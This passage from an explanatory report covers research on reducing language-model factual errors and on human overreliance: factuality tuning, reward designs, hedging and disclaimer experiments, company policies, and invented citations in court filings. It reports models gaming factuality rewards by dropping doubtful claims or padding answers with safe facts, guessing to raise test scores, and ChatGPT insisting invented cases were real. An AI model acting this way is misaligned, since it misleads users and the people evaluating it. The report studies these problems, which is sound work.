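- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- E is the average over all pairs, and log is the natural logarithm.

Answer B below is shortened from an example in the paper, and answer A is made up for comparison.

| Claim about Yo-Yo Ma | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | Paris (right) | Paris (right) |
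| Year of birth | 1955 (right) | 1951 (wrong) |
| Instrument | Cello (right) | Flute (wrong) |
| Collaborator | The violinist Lang Lang (wrong, he is a pianist) | The violinist Lang Lang (wrong) |
| Score | 75% | 25% |

A is therefore the preferred answer. Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both fractions in the loss are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × (log 2 − log ½) = 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626.

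The loss treats each answer as a whole, so training on this pair also makes the model more likely to make the mistake about Lang Lang in answer A. The method still works because, across as many as 13,000 pairs, wrong claims appear more often in losing answers than in winning ones.

### What the training achieved

| Model and fact check | Right claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | Average share right |
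|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 before factuality tuning | 13.8 | 12.2 | 57% |
| Llama 1, Wikipedia | 14.8 | 3.8 | 81% |
| Llama 1, own confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 78% |
| Llama 2 before factuality tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70% |
| Llama 2, Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 90% |
| Llama 2, own confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 85% |

With Wikipedia as the reference, both models made fewer wrong claims and more correct ones. Human raters also found that Llama 1 improved, rating its biographies 58% accurate before tuning and 85% after. The gains were smaller on medical questions. Tuning Llama 1 on its own confidence raised its share of correct medical claims only from 63% to 64% and slightly increased the number of wrong ones.

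The remaining errors could sound plausible. In one biography, the tuned Llama 1 wrote that Greta Gerwig was nominated for the Best Actress Oscar for *Lady Bird*, which she directed but did not act in. Tuning also made the prose plainer and more direct, but Tian and colleagues did not test whether readers found this style more or less convincing.

### Rewards for reasoning models

By 2025, reasoning models had made the problem more pressing. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared two of them with similar models that answer without a long reasoning trace. On six sets of questions that call for long answers, a web search supported 45% of the claims made by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and 55% of those made by DeepSeek V3. The other reasoning model scored 13 percentage points lower than its counterpart. The researchers suspect that developers had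 trained the reasoning models mainly on maths and code, where programs can verify an answer, and had neglected factual accuracy.

They used online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers throughout training and receives a score for each, instead of learning from a fixed set of pairs. This requires fast checking. The fact-checking program they started from took about two minutes per answer, and they cut this to under five seconds. Their reward for a properly formatted answer is:

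reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0)

T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that the search supports. The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. For the third term, another language model compares the answer to one from the original model. λ and μ are the weights on the second and third terms. With λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, an answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.71 for accuracy, 0.03 for detail, and 0.1 if the comparing model prefers it.

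Other researchers have changed what the reward measures. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a reward that combines the correctness of the final answer with the average factual support across the reasoning steps. This could matter to users who read the reasoning trace.

### Scoring better by saying less

A model rewarded for the share of its claims that are right can raise its score by leaving out doubtful ones. When Tian and colleagues tuned Llama 1 using its own confidence, its biographies lost about nine wrong claims and three right ones. Many readers would accept that loss in a biography. But a medical answer that names only two warning signs of a stroke can also be 100% accurate, so a reader who checks its claims will find no error.

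Chen and colleagues noticed the same incentive when they built preference pairs. More accurate answers tended to be shorter, so a model could learn to prefer short answers. They therefore used only pairs whose answers differed in length by 10% or less.

An all-or-nothing reward strengthens the incentive to make fewer claims. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a method that penalises an answer for any factual inconsistency. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing the check, an answer with five claims passes 77% of the time and one with 30 claims passes 21% of the time. Such methods also penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which limits how much it can shorten its answers.

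A model can also pad its answers with safe facts. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It called him an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The table shows the results when they trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with different parts of the reward.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Judge prefers it to the original model |
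|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The model with the best factual scores gave the least useful answers, as judged by GPT-4o. Adding relevance to the reward solved most of this problem but lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. However, the judging and fact-checking were both automatic, and nobody checked the results by hand. A claim can also be true even if a web search doesn't find support for it.

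Another remedy is to penalise omissions. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes rewarding a model both for making true claims and for how many relevant facts it covers from a checklist. The method depends on the quality of the checklist, which a person or program has to write for every question.

### Why models still guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual tests of AI models work against factual accuracy. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave partial credit. When they asked DeepSeek V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three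 attempts.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 76 on average if it guesses and 70 if it leaves those questions unanswered. Guessing raises its test score but also gives users 24 wrong answers on average, compared with none if it doesn't guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each question how confident the model should be before answering. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. When t is 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, so the guessing model now scores 52, while the model that sometimes answers "I don't know" still scores 70.

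The paper also explains why models make some errors even when their training data is good. A model can learn the pattern that most English plurals end in "s", but birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that after its initial training, a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach the model not to answer questions about these facts, but it can't supply facts the model never learned. Looking facts up can help, although under the usual scoring, a model that finds nothing still scores better by guessing than by not answering.

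These results do not give a single error rate for chatbots, because the rate depends heavily on the questions. Chen and colleagues found that a web search supported 75% of DeepSeek V3's claims on one set of questions and 22% on another set designed to be hard. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) reproduces a 2025 comparison of chatbots in which the best model, Claude 3.7, had an error rate of 17%. That model is several generations old, and even with a current figure, a user would not know how often a chatbot is wrong about a particular subject, such as tenancy law.

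### Whether people check an accurate model less

Reducing a model's errors should also reduce the number people accept, as long as they keep checking its answers. But the cost-benefit account from the maze experiments implies that people check less as the AI improves.

The most direct test would randomly assign people to use a model with or without factuality tuning and compare how many errors they accept. No such experiment seems to have been published. None of the 18 studies listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) makes this comparison, but that is weak evidence that no such experiment exists, because the review concentrates on measures aimed at users, such as warnings and source links.

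The nearest evidence comes from experiments on related questions. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when an AI's prediction was confident. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes the task as fact-checking and reports that the AI did better alone than with human help. Putting in less effort when an AI is confident makes sense if its confidence is justified. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the best arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. Their experiment does not show how people respond when a whole system becomes more accurate.

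In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people tried to detect lies with AI systems of different quality. Their final accuracy rose only weakly as the AI improved. People who knew how accurate the AI was became four percentage points more accurate after seeing its advice. Those who did not know gained one point, which was not statistically significant. Chatbot users rarely know how accurate a model is on their kind of question.

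People might also overestimate how much a model has improved. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which errors on easy tasks lowered people's opinion of an AI more than errors on hard tasks did. If factuality tuning mostly removes errors on well-known facts, users would see fewer of the errors that make them suspicious, but the errors on obscure facts would remain.

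Errors may be harder to catch when they are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), data labellers missed a larger share of their targets when the targets were rarer. When one item in ten was a target, they missed 51.1%. Someone reviewing the output of an accurate chatbot faces a similar task, although the labellers were not looking for AI errors. In signal detection terms, this could happen even if people remain just as able to tell errors from correct output, because those who rarely see an error demand more evidence before they call something one.

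The size of an error also affects whether people catch it. In the study behind *EduPanel* (2026), an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts reviewed a set of ratings in which researchers had planted errors. The experts caught 55% of the ratings that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off, and 44% overall. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. A model that stops making large errors may therefore leave its users with fewer errors, but ones that are harder to catch.

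On the other hand, many people already check so little that more accurate models can't reduce their checking much. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites one survey in which fewer than a third of users verified AI-generated content and another in which 66% of employees trusted it without checking. These people benefit when tuning removes errors, because they would have missed almost all of them.

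### The accuracy paradox

Li and colleagues argue that efforts to make AI more accurate can worsen the harm they are supposed to prevent, which they call the "accuracy paradox". In their view, people who hear that a model is usually right assume that the answer they get is right too and stop checking, so the remaining errors do more damage. They argue that even an error rate of 0.1% or 0.2% would be a serious problem in law or medicine, because users could not tell which answers were wrong.

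This is an argument from theory and earlier literature, not an experiment. It also combines two claims, that people will accept a larger share of the errors and that they will be worse off. The first is likely, given the evidence on effort and rare targets. The second depends on how fast checking falls compared with the error rate:

uncaught errors = error rate × (1 − share caught)

The figures below are invented, although the 48% is close to what the experts in the EduPanel study caught.

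| | Error rate | Share of errors caught | Share of errors accepted | Uncaught errors, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 20% | 48% | 52% | 10.4% |
| Large improvement, little checking | 5% | 8% | 92% | 4.6% |
| Small improvement, no checking | 15% | 0% | 100% | 15% |

After the large improvement, users accept 92% of errors instead of 52%, so overreliance looks far worse if researchers measure it as the share of wrong answers that people accept. But the total number of errors users accept falls by more than half. After the small improvement, that total rises, because users stop checking after a drop of only five points in the error rate.

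The first row also implies a limit to the paradox. If tuning brings the error rate below 10.4%, fewer errors get through than before, even if users check nothing. At an error rate of 15%, users need to catch at least 31% of errors to avoid being worse off.

The cost-benefit account gives a rough idea of how far checking would fall as the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose checking always finds the error, and the effort it takes is spread evenly between zero and some maximum. The share of answers worth checking is then proportional to the error rate. If people catch 48% of errors when the AI is wrong 20% of the time, they will catch 36% when it is wrong 15% of the time and 12% when it is wrong 5% of the time. Uncaught errors fall from 10.4% of all answers to 9.6% and then to 4.4%. The paradox would arise from this starting point only if users cut their checking by more than the improvement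 justifies.

When an AI becomes more accurate, uncaught errors can rise even if users respond sensibly, but only if users were already catching more than half of the errors. On the same assumptions, people would catch 72% of errors from an AI that was wrong 30% of the time, and 8.4% of its answers would be uncaught errors. Cutting its error rate to 20% would raise the share of uncaught errors to 10.4%, because people would check less. Users would still gain overall from the reduced effort. If a right answer is worth $1, the combined cost of errors and checking falls from 19.2 to 15.2 cents per answer. However, if a lawyer saves effort by checking less and misses more errors as a result, the client bears some of the loss.

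*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different mathematical model. In this model, a worker with limited time can put more effort into each project or take on more projects. A better AI always improves their joint results if the worker judges its ability correctly. If the worker overestimates it, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range a better AI makes the results worse. Underestimating the AI only slows the improvement. Qi and Wang did not test this on people, but their result suggests that a developer who makes a model somewhat more accurate could do harm by advertising it as highly reliable.

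The calculation gives a wrong birth year the same weight as a wrong drug dose and leaves out any harm that right answers might do, such as a loss of practice. It also assumes that the number of questions stays fixed. Someone who asks the original model 100 questions accepts about ten errors. If the better model, with its 5% error rate, leads them to ask 300, they accept about 14. That may still be an improvement if they would otherwise have guessed the answers to the extra questions, but not if they would have asked a doctor.

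### Paying people to check

Organisations that need a person to check AI output could try to keep that person's effort up by paying for results. Bastani and Cachon (2025) found that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, an organisation might sensibly accept occasional failures, delay adopting the AI, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps its staff alert.

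*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version, in which the final error rate is p(1 − q(e)), where p is the AI's error rate and q(e) is the share of its errors that a reviewer catches with effort e. This is the uncaught-errors formula, with the share caught depending on effort.

A simple case shows where the cost comes from. Let the reviewer catch a share of errors equal to their effort, so that q(e) = e, and let effort cost them e²/2. If they earn R for each final answer that is right, they earn R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2 on average, after subtracting the cost of effort. The best choice for them is e = pR. To make them catch half the AI's errors, the organisation has to set R at 0.5/p:

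| AI error rate | Payment per right answer needed to catch half the errors |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 5% | 10 |
| 1% | 50 |

The payment, measured in the same units as the cost of effort, rises as the AI becomes more accurate because a reviewer who does nothing earns it more often. When the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, that reviewer already earns it on 99% of answers. Yin and colleagues show that any payment based only on the accuracy of the final answers, however elaborate the scheme, has to grow without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

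One proposed solution is for the organisation to plant errors in the AI's output on a small, random share of tasks and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. In the simple case, a reviewer's effort equals the share of planted errors multiplied by the bonus, whatever the AI's own error rate. Planting errors in 5% of tasks with a bonus of 10 would make the reviewer catch half of all errors, at an average cost of 0.25 per task. This assumes that reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones, which is difficult to arrange if the real ones are subtle. The method also suits paid reviewers better than members of the public, since a chatbot that deliberately gave some patients false medical advice would be dangerous.

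The Wharton summary instead suggests using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are wrong. If the errors could be anywhere, a user has to check every answer to find them all. But if they all fall within a recognisable tenth of the answers, the user only has to check that tenth, half of which is wrong. Factuality tuning lowers the error rate, but it doesn't by itself help users locate the remaining errors.

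## Disclaimers, uncertainty highlighting and withheld answers

Developers use output policies, such as disclaimers, hedges and refusals, to limit harm from errors that remain after training. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three such measures in one experiment with 400 crowd workers, three of whom they later excluded.

Each participant answered two difficult five-option LSAT questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common. Participants earned $1.28 plus up to 26 cents for accuracy. As in other experiments of this design, answering before seeing the advice may have reduced overreliance in all groups.

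The comparison group saw a recommended answer with a short argument for it. The other groups saw the same advice with one change:

- **Disclaimer.** A closing sentence reminded people to verify the information, because the model might not know their full context. It was the same under every piece of advice.
- **Highlighting.** Words were red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and pink if it was between 37% and 61%. Participants knew that the colours meant "uncertain" and "slightly uncertain", but not how the researchers had chosen the words.
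- **Implicit answer.** On the LSAT, the advice argued for an option without naming it. For the jars, it left out the final calculation, so people had to work out the recommended number themselves.

### Fewer accepted errors without better judgement

The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jars, "followed" means moving more than halfway from the first guess to the recommended number, such as from 600 to 750 when the advice was 800.

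| Advice shown | LSAT: good advice followed | LSAT: bad advice followed | Jars: good advice followed | Jars: bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the LSAT, highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced overreliance (p = .01 and p = .002). Both groups also followed good advice less often, but not significantly so. Only the disclaimer both reduced overreliance and led people to follow good advice more often, and it raised d′ from 0.26 to 0.70.

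The evidence for that success is weak. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance as the share of good advice people followed divided by the share of bad advice they followed. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = .04), but this was the only significant result among twelve tests of the ratio, and the researchers did not correct for multiple tests. The result also comes from only two LSAT questions. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars.

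Another weakness of the ratio is that it can rise when people merely become more cautious. For the same set of decisions by the comparison group, it was 1.07 when any movement towards the recommended number counted as following the advice, and 1.45 when only full adoption counted.

It is also unclear how the disclaimer could have helped. The same sentence appeared under every answer, so it could help people tell right answers from wrong ones only by making them examine the advice more closely. But people who saw it spent about as long on the advice as the comparison group. They had also agreed not to use outside sources, so they could check the advice only by thinking it through again.

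None of the changes significantly affected final accuracy. On the LSAT, people got 36% of the questions right alone and 46% after advice, but could have expected 50% if they had accepted all of it. For the jars, the average error was 46% before the advice and 47% after.

Part of the reason is that avoiding overreliance did not always earn a mark. Someone who switched from one wrong LSAT option to another counted as overreliant, but would have been wrong either way. By contrast, following good advice always turned a wrong answer into a right one. Taken at face value, the highlighting figures mean that people lost about nine marks per 100 questions when the advice was good and saved only about six per 100 when it was bad. Highlighting would then have lowered scores slightly even with an AI that was wrong half the time.

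### Time and confidence

Implicit answers took people the longest. In the jar task, the ratio of time spent on the advice to time spent on the first guess was nearly twice as high for people given implicit answers as for the comparison group. Yet they followed good and bad advice equally often. The extra effort went into working out what the AI recommended rather than how many beans were in the jar. Some people probably kept their first guess because they did not want to do the sum, and others may have done it wrong.

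The paper gives p = .17 for the drop from 80% to 45% in following good advice on the jars. This may be a misprint, since a smaller drop, from 91% to 67%, was significant (p < .001) when any movement towards the advice counted as following it.

On the LSAT, people's confidence rose more after they had followed bad advice or rejected good advice than after they had made the right choice (p = .02). Within the individual groups, this difference was significant only with highlighting (p = .03). Highlighting reduced overreliance, but it raised confidence more when people had misjudged the advice. The disclaimer again did better, since people who saw it and followed the advice gained less confidence when the advice was bad than when it was good (p = .04).

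Participants rated advice with highlighting as less accurate and less helpful than unchanged advice, and said it gave them less confidence.

### What a highlighted word means

The highlighting marks a word in red when the model gave it a low probability, but readers naturally take the red to mean that a fact may be wrong. It can draw attention to a harmless word, for example when the model splits its probability between "big" and "large" although the meaning is certain. It can also leave an error unmarked, for example when the model gives a high probability to a wrong date that appeared often in its training data.

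Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared highlighting with two alternatives. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, a small model released in 2024. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, one saw highlighted words, one saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, and one saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and arguments for and against it, each with its own score. Everyone could open links or search the web.

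Here, highlighting made people agree with the AI more. Their agreement with right answers rose from 82.7% to 88.6%, and with wrong answers from 51.7% to 57.3%. The nearly equal increases suggest that people became more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Perhaps marking a few words in red made the unmarked words look as if they had passed a check. Neither experiment tested this, and the procedures differed in other ways, so it is unclear why highlighting had the opposite effect on the LSAT.

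People who saw the diagram checked the answers less. They opened links in 32% of cases, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web in 25% of cases instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources. Accuracy was almost the same in the two groups (64.6% and 65.7%), so the diagram may have compensated for the reduced checking. The checking also may not have helped much, since a web search could not easily settle these questions.

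### "I'm not sure, but..."

A model can also express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied this in *I'm Not Sure, But*, before Sunnie Kim led the experiment with the fictional chatbot Theta. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most of the participants had help from a fictional search engine. Its answers came from an earlier generation of AI, Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and four of the eight were wrong.

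For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". Another group saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but". The researchers hedged answers at random, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

People who saw first-person hedges answered correctly 72.8% of the time, compared with 63.9% for people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges had a smaller, non-significant effect, with 67.9% of answers correct. The table breaks down the results, with d′ calculated from the two acceptance rates. The rates are estimates from an exploratory analysis, so comparisons between groups are rough.

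| Answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-hedge group | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |

Within the first-person group, a hedge made people accept fewer of both right and wrong answers and barely changed d′, as one would expect of a random hedge. But this group also accepted fewer wrong answers than the no-hedge group when the answers were unhedged. Perhaps seeing hedges on some answers made people more careful with the rest, although chance differences between the groups could also explain it.

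A first-person hedge lowered participants' accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI's answer was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the answer was wrong. These figures suggest that, roughly, such a hedge helps if the answer has less than about a 74% chance of being right and does harm above that. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 57%. A model with reliable confidence estimates could hedge only the doubtful answers and do better than the random hedges in the experiment.

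Models do not yet express uncertainty well. *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, a 2026 paper on how models communicate risk, cites research in which models tended to give decisive answers and hedged little. It also describes an earlier study in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. Training a model to admit ignorance could therefore help users by removing some guesses and making the remaining hedges worth heeding.

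The choice of words matters a great deal when people have little else to go on. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on trivia answers introduced by different phrases:

| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

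All the percentages are multiples of four, so each phrase may have received only about 25 judgements, and small differences between phrases mean little. Still, the percentages vary far more than in the medical experiment, where people accepted 48% of the wrong answers that began with "I'm not sure". Those answers also gave a full explanation with links, which probably influenced people more than the few words of doubt at the start.

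First-person hedges also made people less keen to use the search engine again. Their intention to do so was 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. A company that wants to keep its users therefore has a reason to avoid the wording that reduced overreliance most.

### The rules companies set

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave, and OpenAI revises it in response to experience and feedback (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In the 27 October 2025 version, ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors include expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions (OpenAI, 2025).

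In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists the rules in the February 2025 version of the spec. Under one rule, the model should provide information without giving regulated advice. For example, it could explain the usual treatments for back pain without prescribing one to a particular person. The instruction to express uncertainty is a guideline, the weakest level of instruction, which the context of a conversation can override.

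OpenAI's usage policies apply to the people and businesses that use its models. The October 2025 version prohibited them from using OpenAI's services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without the appropriate involvement of a licensed professional. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI · Usage Policies* (2026), an archive entry, records an update on 5 March 2026.

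Anthropic calls its equivalent of the Model Spec a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, the company asks its Claude models to convey how sure they are, and treats unnecessary warnings and disclaimers as a fault. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for working code may not want a programming lesson, but someone who has said they want to improve their skills should get a different kind of help.

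Compared with a disclaimer, this standard more directly addresses the worry that AI answers replace people's own reasoning. It does less to prevent ordinary overreliance, because a person can endorse relying on an answer without knowing it is wrong.

These documents prescribe how models should behave and are not studies of users. A company can confirm that its model hedges or refers people to doctors by reading the model's answers, but it has to observe users to find out whether they accept fewer errors as a result. The experiment by Kim and colleagues shows that companies can do this, since most of the researchers worked at Microsoft and used answers from a Microsoft product. They recommend that developers test expressions of uncertainty on users before release, and that regulators avoid blanket requirements for them until there is more research.

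### Warnings under every answer

A warning that appears under every answer may become less effective over time, just as hospital staff can stop noticing an alarm that keeps going off for no reason. Bo and colleagues raise this possibility. Their participants saw the disclaimer four times in about ten minutes, so the experiment could not show whether its effect would last.

There is good reason to expect the warning's effect to fade. Half the advice in the experiment was bad, so a reminder to verify it was often justified. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, 19 out of 20 warnings appear under correct answers. People who check after each warning will usually find nothing wrong, and on the cost-benefit account from the maze experiments, they will sensibly stop checking.

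Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one study they describe, medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as often with the standard warning that it can make mistakes as without it. The students may have seen the warning too often to notice it, or may already have known that ChatGPT makes mistakes. In another study, an intervention focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

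More specific warnings seem to work better. The review cites an experiment across three kinds of task in which people who received descriptions of where an AI tended to fail caught more errors and relied on the AI more appropriately. Unlike a general disclaimer, such a description gives people a reason to treat some answers differently from others. Bo and colleagues similarly suggest showing disclaimers only where errors are especially likely, though this risks making people trust answers without a disclaimer even more.

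Companies may also want warnings for legal protection, which does not depend on whether anyone pays attention to them. Some participants in the medical experiment guessed that the system hedged to avoid blame. Blanchard and colleagues think the protection is limited. They cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

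### What people do instead

A refusal prevents people from accepting a wrong answer from that model, but it also deprives them of a right one. Whether they end up better off depends on what they do next. Someone with a rash may look it up on a hospital's website, ask a less careful chatbot, or do nothing.

The medical experiment by Kim and colleagues offers indirect evidence about withholding answers, because it included a group without access to the AI. That group searched the web for 93% of the questions. They answered 74.2% correctly, compared with 63.9% for people who saw the AI's answers without hedges, and took about half a minute less per question. So for these questions, people would have been better off if the AI had withheld its answers.

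However, the AI was right only half the time. The results for its right and wrong answers can be used to estimate what would happen with a more accurate AI.

| Share of AI answers that are right | Accuracy with AI answers | Accuracy without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 71% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 83% | 77% |

The figures in the first row differ slightly from the reported averages because they come from separate statistical models. The calculation assumes that people would treat a more accurate AI the same way. On that assumption, refusing makes people more accurate if the model would be right less than about three quarters of the time, and less accurate otherwise. A rule to refuse all medical questions would therefore make people less accurate on subjects where the model is right more often than that.

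Accurate answers do not guarantee good decisions, though. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study of ten medical scenarios in which the models did well on their own, but members of the public who consulted them were no better at identifying the condition or deciding what to do than people who used their usual resources. For people like these, a refusal from the chatbot might have done little harm. But both experiments gave participants a question to answer, so they do not show what someone at home would do after a refusal, especially if the question was embarrassing or a doctor was hard to reach.

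## Invented citations in court filings

Court filings are a useful test of overreliance outside the laboratory. Lawyers are trained to check their sources, and those with access to a legal database can usually find out within minutes whether a case exists. Lawyers who cite an invented case risk fines, suspension and public embarrassment.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were and that he could find them in legal databases. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers who had filed the brief stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm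 to pay $5,000, largely because they had misled the court instead of correcting the mistake. Damien Charlotin's online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a summary of the case.

### How false quotations reached an appeal court

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit described in detail how a lawyer came to file false quotations. John Farris was appealing against a sentence that the trial court had increased because of his leading role in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had practised for 40 years without being disciplined.

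1. In August 2025, Howe's office acquired CoCounsel, an AI tool that comes with the legal database Westlaw.
2. A member of staff uploaded documents from the trial court, and CoCounsel drafted the brief.
3. Howe worked on the draft for six hours but did not properly check its sources.
4. He filed it on 21 October 2025, a date given by the AI Incident Database. The file was still called "CoCounsel Skill Results". He later filed a reply brief, prepared in the same way, that repeated two of the false quotations.
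5. The file name made the judges suspicious, and they found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited. They ordered Howe to explain himself, and he admitted what had happened.

All the sources were real, so looking up the case names would have revealed nothing wrong. Searching the opinions for the quoted words would have exposed the false quotations within minutes. The brief also misdescribed two cases, which Howe could have discovered only by reading them. In one, the court had upheld a sentence increase that the brief described as reversed. Howe spent six hours on the draft, but he used that time to work on the text rather than check its sources.

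The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. Farris had to wait while a new lawyer started the briefs over.

In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court in North Carolina reprimanded a government lawyer for a similar mistake. He testified that he had accidentally saved another document over his draft, panicked and used AI to catch up. The opposing party noticed the false quotations. The court found the lawyer's legal arguments valid even though the quotations supporting them were false. A colleague who checked only the brief's arguments might therefore have approved it.

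### What the database counts

Charlotin lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and discussed the AI use more than in passing. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He does not try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the database listed 2,203 cases on 19 October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 cases, someone had cited a real authority for a claim it did not support. The database had listed 116 cases in May 2025, when the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalled his hope that publicity about *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes.

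Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, broke down the American cases by year. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports Canadian figures from a separate database.

| Year | US cases involving a lawyer | Canadian cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 0 |
| 2024 | 14 | 8 |
| 2025 | 207 | 104 |
| 2026 | 361 (to 12 October) | 146 (to 24 September) |

Most of the cases in these databases involve people representing themselves, who account for 885 of the 1,492 American cases in Charlotin's database and 83% of the Canadian ones. They often lack a subscription to a legal database, and some don't know that AI can invent cases. Lawyers' cases are therefore the better test of whether training and penalties prevent overreliance.

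### Why a rising count does not show that safeguards failed

The number of recorded cases depends on three things:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with a false citation × share of those that a court notices and discusses

Safeguards are meant to reduce the second factor, but the other two have probably grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That increase is too small to explain the growth in cases by itself, but the survey did not measure how many filings people wrote with AI. Courts also now know what to look for, and Charlotin and the Free Law Project, a non-profit, have built tools for checking citations.

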